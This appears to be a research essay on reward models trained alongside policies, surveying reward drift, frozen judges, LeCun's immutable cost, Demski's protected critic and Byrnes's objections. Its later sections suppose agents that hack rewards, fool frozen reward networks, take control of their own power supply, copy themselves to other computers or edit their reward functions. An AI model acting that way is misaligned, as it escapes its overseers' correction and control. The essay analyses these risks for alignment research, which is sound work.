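Several results fit this account, although none isolates it. In the SAVE experiments, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 69.2% to 67.7% when they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They explain that this rule forces the two scores apart even when both answers are right or both are wrong, so the reward model learns superficial differences in structure. Batjargal and Tomuro discuss a 2026 experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a model that learned to repair bugs it had generated became better at repairing its own bugs and worse at repairing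 bugs written by people.

One approach is to search for cases that the reward model scores wrongly. For example, a reward model might give 2 points for headings and 1 for a right answer, so a wrong answer with headings would score 2 and a right answer without them would score 1. Training on that pair with a step size of 1 would lower the credit for headings to 1.27 and raise the credit for being right to 1.73, so the right answer would score higher.

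Searching for a reward model's errors requires a reliable way to decide which answer is right. The SAVE paper describes its method as adversarial because, under certain assumptions, a policy that maximises its reward also exposes the reward model's errors. The paper's comparison with a frozen policy gives this some support. But SAVE's labels come from the reward model itself. If that model mistakenly favours answers with headings, it would label a wrong answer with headings as the better one, and training on that label would strengthen the mistake.

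Running code provides a more independent check. Batjargal and Tomuro describe ACE, a system that learns to write both programs and unit tests meant to expose their flaws. Execution shows whether a program passes a test, but a test with a wrong expected result could still mislead both the program writer and the test writer. Any adversarial method in which the networks generate the standard used to judge them has the same weakness.

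### A frozen judge that stayed accurate

A reward model's scores can also stay useful without updates. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) adjusted two parameters of a judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then left it unchanged while the policy trained. The judge's output is meant to be a true probability, so about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 should be right.

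The policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the judge had about 26 billion. After 100 steps, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key. A random reward produced a gain of only 0.65 points, so most of the improvement came from the judge's scores. Both researchers work for the company that built the judge.

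The study is distinctive because it checked the judge on the policy's own answers as they changed. Every run recorded the answer key's verdicts, but only one run used them in training, as its reward. Across 25,600 answers, the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual share of right answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a similar judge whose probabilities came directly from a language model's next-token predictions. The calibrated judge also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably at every level of difficulty, and the researchers found no sign of reward hacking.

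This seems to contradict the collapse of Cooper's frozen reward model, but Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was far larger than the policy, while Cooper's reward model was about the same size as its policies. Their run also ended after 100 steps, and Cooper's frozen model failed at around step 120. Batch sizes differed, so the steps aren't directly comparable, but a longer run might have exposed weaknesses in the calibrated judge too.

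The judge was less accurate on hard problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. It therefore overrated answers to problems the policy rarely solved, rather than favouring what the policy already did well. Because the judge was frozen, this error did not come from drift. The policy trained in this run scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

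### The missing test of attainability

None of these studies tests whether a jointly trained reward model's scores rise most for outcomes the policy reaches most often. Cooper's fixed benchmark comes close to the snapshot test, but the paper reports only average accuracy. The average could stay at 89.7% while accuracy rose from 90% to 94% on problems the policy usually solves and fell from 89.4% to 85.4% on an equal number it rarely solves. Mutual-Taught reports changes by subject but doesn't record how often the policy succeeds in each. Agnihotri and Kapoor separate problems by difficulty, but their judge doesn't learn during the run.

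Ordinary training already produces much of the necessary data. With 16 answers per problem and an answer key, researchers can estimate how often the policy solves each problem. They could then run the snapshot test on a fixed set of right and wrong answers. If the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers grew on problems the policy usually solves and shrank on those it rarely solves, the reward model would be becoming worse at separating right answers from wrong ones where the policy most needs guidance.

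That pattern alone would not prove that the policy caused the change, because hard problems may also be harder to judge. A better experiment would train two copies of the reward model, each alongside a policy with a different strength, such as algebra for one and geometry for the other. If each reward model began to overrate the subject its own policy was good at, difficulty alone could not explain the result. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the same experiment would need new human comparisons that include answers the policy seldom writes.

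## Whether some part of the reward must stay fixed

Many of the more stable joint systems keep something out of training's reach, such as Cooper's answer key or the fixed reference return in meta-gradient methods. Majority voting has nothing of the kind, and its long runs often collapsed. Several researchers have argued that any system which trains its own evaluator needs a part that training can't change. The argument has four steps:

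1. Training changes a system in whatever direction improves its evaluation.
2. If training can also change the evaluator, the evaluation can improve through better behaviour or through an easier standard.
3. An easier standard is often quicker to reach.
4. Unless part of the evaluator is fixed, the standard will therefore slide toward what the system already does.

The two-outcome example followed these steps when training adjusted the reward's parameter $w$ to increase the same return as the policy. But when the reward learned from a person's labels, an easier standard increased its error, so training didn't favour easing the standard. The second step therefore holds only for some ways of updating the evaluator.

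### LeCun's immutable cost

The best-known proposal for a fixed part comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that sketches a design for an autonomous agent. The agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. A perception module estimates the state of the world, $s$, a world model predicts future states, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost of a state is

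$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The intrinsic costs, $IC_i$, are hard-wired. For a robot, they might register an overloaded joint, a low battery or a failure to stand up. The trainable costs, $TC_j$, form a critic that learns to predict later intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, the agent retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded $\delta$ steps later, and reduces the squared error

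$$\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \|^2$$

A further module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so that the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times.

LeCun writes that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He doesn't derive this claim, but the critic's squared error suggests one possible reason. Suppose a flat battery has an intrinsic cost of 0.9 and the critic predicted only 0.1. If training could adjust both numbers, a gradient step would lower the cost as much as it raised the prediction, so the critic's mistake would reduce the robot's incentive to avoid flat batteries.

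#### Fixed parameters with changing inputs

Even if the parameters of the intrinsic cost are fixed, its inputs can change, because they come from a trained perception module. LeCun notes that the gradient of the cost can flow back into perception, for learning as well as planning. Suppose the robot's battery is at 30%, perception multiplies the true charge $b$ by a learned factor $k$, and the intrinsic cost is $1 - kb$. With $k = 1$, the cost is 0.7. One gradient descent step on $k$, with step size 1, raises $k$ to 1.3 and lowers the cost to 0.61. After eight steps, the robot perceives a full battery, although the true charge is still 30% and the cost function hasn't changed.

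Training perception to match a meter reading limits this error. If the loss includes half the squared error of the perceived charge, weighted by $\lambda$, the perceived charge settles $1/\lambda$ above the true one. With $\lambda = 10$, the robot perceives a charge of 40% when the true charge is 30%. The error disappears only if the cost gradient never changes perception.

The configurator's weights present a similar risk. Suppose the intrinsic cost is 0.7 for a low battery and 0.1 for joint strain. If each has a weight of one half, the total is 0.4. A configurator that learned to minimize this total, with weights that must sum to 1, would put all the weight on joint strain and lower the total to 0.1. The weights act like $w$ in the two-outcome example, so the agent's standard can drift toward what it already achieves even if every intrinsic cost is immutable.

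### Demski's protected predictor

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski (2019) reaches a two-part design by asking how a learner uses feedback to improve. When a learner makes a prediction, the observed result shows which way to adjust it. A forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance and then sees rain knows that the forecast should have been higher. But an agent that sweeps a floor and gets a reward of 2 doesn't find out what it would have got for repairing the clock, or which of its movements deserve the credit.

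Demski conjectures that a policy can learn to act only by using updates from a part that learns to predict, such as a critic. Practical interests must not affect how the critic learns, because they could corrupt the credit assignment that the policy depends on.

His example of such corruption comes from learning classifier systems, which John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. These systems contained many small rules that paid one another under the bucket-brigade algorithm. A rule that produced a good result received money and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it, which did the same. The algorithm was meant to support useful chains of rules, but it also supported parasitic rules.

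Suppose a clock-repair rule earns a reward of 10 and passes half to whichever rule activated it. A rule that finds the screwdriver deserves that share, because the repair would fail without it. But a rule that activates the repair rule only when the robot already holds the screwdriver and is about to start the repair anyway also collects 5, while contributing nothing. Some researchers stopped rewarding individual rules and instead evolved whole sets, judging each set by its overall performance.

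Demski regards backpropagation as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. It gives each part credit according to how the result would change if that part changed slightly, so a part with no effect gets none. But this protects the policy only if the critic's estimates are accurate. If training could raise the value the critic assigns to a freed gear, the policy would get more reinforcement for freeing it without repairing any more clocks.

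Demski's critic learns from every new observation, but he argues that only prediction error should change it. He also assumes that the reward is feedback from outside, so his argument doesn't show that a reward model needs fixed parameters.

#### His objections to his own design

Demski finds the two-level design unsatisfying because it needs two learning procedures where one would seem more natural, and because it prevents practical concerns from guiding prediction. An agent with limited computing power should concentrate on predicting what matters. A household robot, for example, needs better forecasts of whether a repair will succeed than of where each speck of dust will land, but deciding which forecast matters more is a practical judgement.

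The design also resembles two agents in one body, one pursuing accuracy and the other utility. If the utility-seeking agent escaped the restrictions that protect the accuracy-seeking one, it would destroy the structure that lets it act effectively. Demski presents this as speculation and says he doesn't assign high probability to the broader conclusions.

### Learning to act without a predictor

Policy-gradient methods weaken the claim that learning to act requires a predictor, because their errors in assigning credit cancel out on average. Demski added a discussion of these methods after readers raised them. He accepts that they avoid much of the problem, but notes that their updates are noisier and that they assume similar situations keep recurring.

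In the household robot example, a critic reduces noise, but the robot can learn without one. When the robot picks each task half the time and discounts future rewards, the average policy update is $-0.045$, toward sweeping. Without a baseline, the robot needs about 1,030 episodes before the standard error of the average update is as small as the update itself. With a critic that supplies the correct state value as a baseline, it needs about 670, a third fewer.

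GRPO, the method used in many of the language-model experiments, needs no trained critic to predict reward because a developer can give the model the same prompt many times. An agent that meets each situation only once would find it much harder to learn without such predictions.

Evolution is Demski's other counterexample. Genes that lead to more offspring become more common, without any separate part that predicts their value. However, engineers can't simply copy this method, because they need an evaluator to decide which candidates survive. Animals can't use it to learn within a lifetime either, since evolution's signal arrives through births and deaths.

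The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats evolution and markets as slow sources of ground truth for the faster learners inside them. An animal might learn to ignore pain, but if this made it die young, it would leave fewer descendants. The animal's internal evaluator can therefore change while natural selection, which is outside it, still acts against harmful changes. Developers who choose among training runs can provide a similar check if they don't choose by the learned reward.

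### Byrnes's objection: the fixed cost may be wrong

An immutable cost preserves its designer's mistakes. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost would probably produce a dangerous agent. For example, if the intrinsic cost penalizes an empty battery and people might decline to recharge it, the agent has a reason to take control of its own power supply.

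LeCun also suggests social drives, such as a low cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby people. His paper doesn't specify how to compute this, so Byrnes offers a guess. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame for things like human joy, praise and pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designer freezes it as part of the intrinsic cost. An agent could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also make films with strange textures that fool the frozen network.

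The critic adds a separate problem. It learns from costs the agent has already experienced, but the actor uses it to judge untried plans. The more plans the actor considers, the more likely it is to find one that the critic badly misjudges. Suppose a familiar plan has a known cost of 2, every untried plan has a true cost of 5, and the critic's errors on untried plans are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the actor considers ten untried plans, there is about a 1% chance that the critic rates at least one of them better than the familiar plan. If it considers 1,000, the chance is about 74%.

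These errors make unfamiliar plans look better, unlike drift toward the achievable, which favours familiar ones. Experience can correct them, because the agent incurs the true penalty of 5 when it tries the plan. In this example, an average of 1.35 of the 1,000 plans look better than the familiar one, so the agent would soon return to it. But Byrnes (2025) points out in *Reward Function Design* that correction comes too late for some plans, such as copying the agent to another computer or editing its reward function.

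He uses addictive drugs to illustrate the gap between a critic and a fixed reward. Many people avoid a drug that their innate reward system would strongly favour because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take medicines that make alcohol unpleasant or block the effects of opioids, in effect editing their own reward. This is sensible for the person, but if an agent did the same, a designer who relied on a fixed reward to control it would lose that control.

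Making the critic more accurate solves only part of the problem. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes warns that if the critic fits a faulty reward too well, the agent will exploit the faults. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent might kidnap people's families to obtain it. One remedy is to stop updating the critic in certain situations, but this can leave other mistakes uncorrected.

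#### Replies from readers

In the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post, a reader objects that LeCun's intrinsic cost would receive the perception module's internal representation, not raw video. Byrnes replies that this might reduce one of the generalisation problems but would make labelling harder, since people can't easily read the representation. He also asks how an immutable cost can keep its meaning as the representation changes, which is the difficulty in the battery example.

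Another reader regards immutability as a matter of degree. On this view, a "fixed" cost is one that engineers revise slowly and cautiously between versions, and other parts of the agent should also change slowly enough for people to keep up. But in the two-outcome example, slowing changes to the reward made no difference from most starting points, so slow revision helps mainly if people use the time to check the cost against something independent.

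Checking against a fixed metric may not be enough if the metric is unreliable. Westover and Khandelwal, with a colleague at Redwood Research, describe an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if each is chosen using fixed but unreliable metrics. They consider this an important possibility but think it won't hold in every case.

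A third reader argues that an agent could get around a physically immutable cost without altering it. It could add a module that changes the cost's output or give itself false memories. It could also avoid information that would trigger a high cost, so a robot that finds broken clocks painful might stop looking at clocks.

A comment on the 2025 post suggests treating the reward as evidence of what is valuable, not as the valuable thing itself. An agent that knew the evidence could be wrong would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions. This could make a mistaken reward less dangerous, but the agent would still need a way to learn when the evidence was unreliable.

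Byrnes accepts that LeCun's list of drives could be improved, but he claims that nobody has yet proposed an intrinsic cost that gives strong grounds for expecting a safe agent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he is still considering how an agent could fail even with drives modelled on human social instincts. For instance, it might care about the wrong set of beings, or its honesty might depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a much more capable AI.

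### If the reward isn't the policy's goal

Policy-gradient training doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue whatever the reward measures, though the argument for a fixed reward often depends on this assumption. The reward scales an update that strengthens whatever computation led to the action. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognise rubbish and carry it there without representing the reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the robot may instead learn to carry things to red objects.

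Reward drift therefore doesn't immediately give such a policy a new goal. It changes the direction of later updates, and the effect depends on how long those updates continue and what the policy has already learned. Suppose the original reward makes repairing worth 0.2 more than sweeping, and then drift makes sweeping worth 0.2 more for 50 units of training time. With the logistic policy used earlier, a robot that chose repair 99% of the time before the drift would still choose it 98.9% of the time afterwards, while one that chose it half the time would end up choosing it 13% of the time.

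Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't undo those updates. The second robot would need another 50 units under the original reward to return to where it started. The snapshot test should therefore cover all of training, since a sound final snapshot could follow a long period of bad updates. The policy also needs its own tests, because even a completely fixed reward can't show whether the robot has learned to look for bins or for red objects.

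Unlike an agent trained only by policy gradient, LeCun's agent has an actor that searches for actions that minimise the cost. If the cost or the critic changes, the search can produce different behaviour immediately, without any policy training. His case for protecting the cost is therefore stronger for planning agents. Language models fall somewhere between the two. Their pretraining text includes discussion of rewards and grading, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about how to obtain reward, though experiments are needed to test whether it does.

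### Three things a designer could fix

A designer can prevent different kinds of change in the reward by keeping its parameters fixed, using a source of labels that doesn't depend on the policy, or blocking gradients from the policy's objective to the reward.

| What stays fixed | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reward's parameters | Training can't change the score for a given input | Perception changes the input, or the policy exploits a wrong score |
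| The source of the labels | The policy's habits can't redefine a good result | Rare outcomes get few labels, or another gradient outweighs the labels |
| The path of the gradient | The policy's objective can't directly make the reward easier | The reward learns from labels that the policy produces |

LeCun's worry about drift doesn't require the fixed parameters he calls for. The intrinsic cost supplies the critic's labels, so it must not change merely because a change would reduce the critic's error or the agent's discomfort. People could still correct it without causing that kind of drift. His ban on outside modification is stricter than this worry requires, and it would make the mistakes Byrnes describes permanent. The failure of Cooper's frozen reward model is also evidence against the ban.

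Demski's argument supports restricting where the gradient flows, since his predictor may learn from observations but not from what would benefit the policy. This restriction alone doesn't prevent drift. A reward based on majority voting can drift even though each update treats it as a constant, because the updated policy produces the next vote.

The evolutionary example supports using an independent source of labels, because organisms can't redefine evolutionary success by changing what they find rewarding. The policy-gradient argument also supports this, and it implies that the labels matter most while the policy's probability is still spread across several options.

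Byrnes's account of human compassion suggests a way to protect the labels, though his objection doesn't favour fixed parameters. He proposes that people have a learned detector for the presence and feelings of others. It updates only when innate cues, such as a face or a voice, indicate that someone is there, but it still responds to thoughts about absent people. This account is simplified and speculative. A household robot could similarly update its reward model when its owner has inspected a clock, but not when the only evidence of a repair is the robot's own report.

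An independent source of labels works best when the gradient path is also closed. The labels may change as people's preferences do. Without the cooperative gradient in the two-outcome example, even weak human labels would eventually have brought $w$ to the right value. The agent's actions can still influence the people who provide the labels, so counterfactual reward learning bases the reward on what those people would have said under a fixed default policy.
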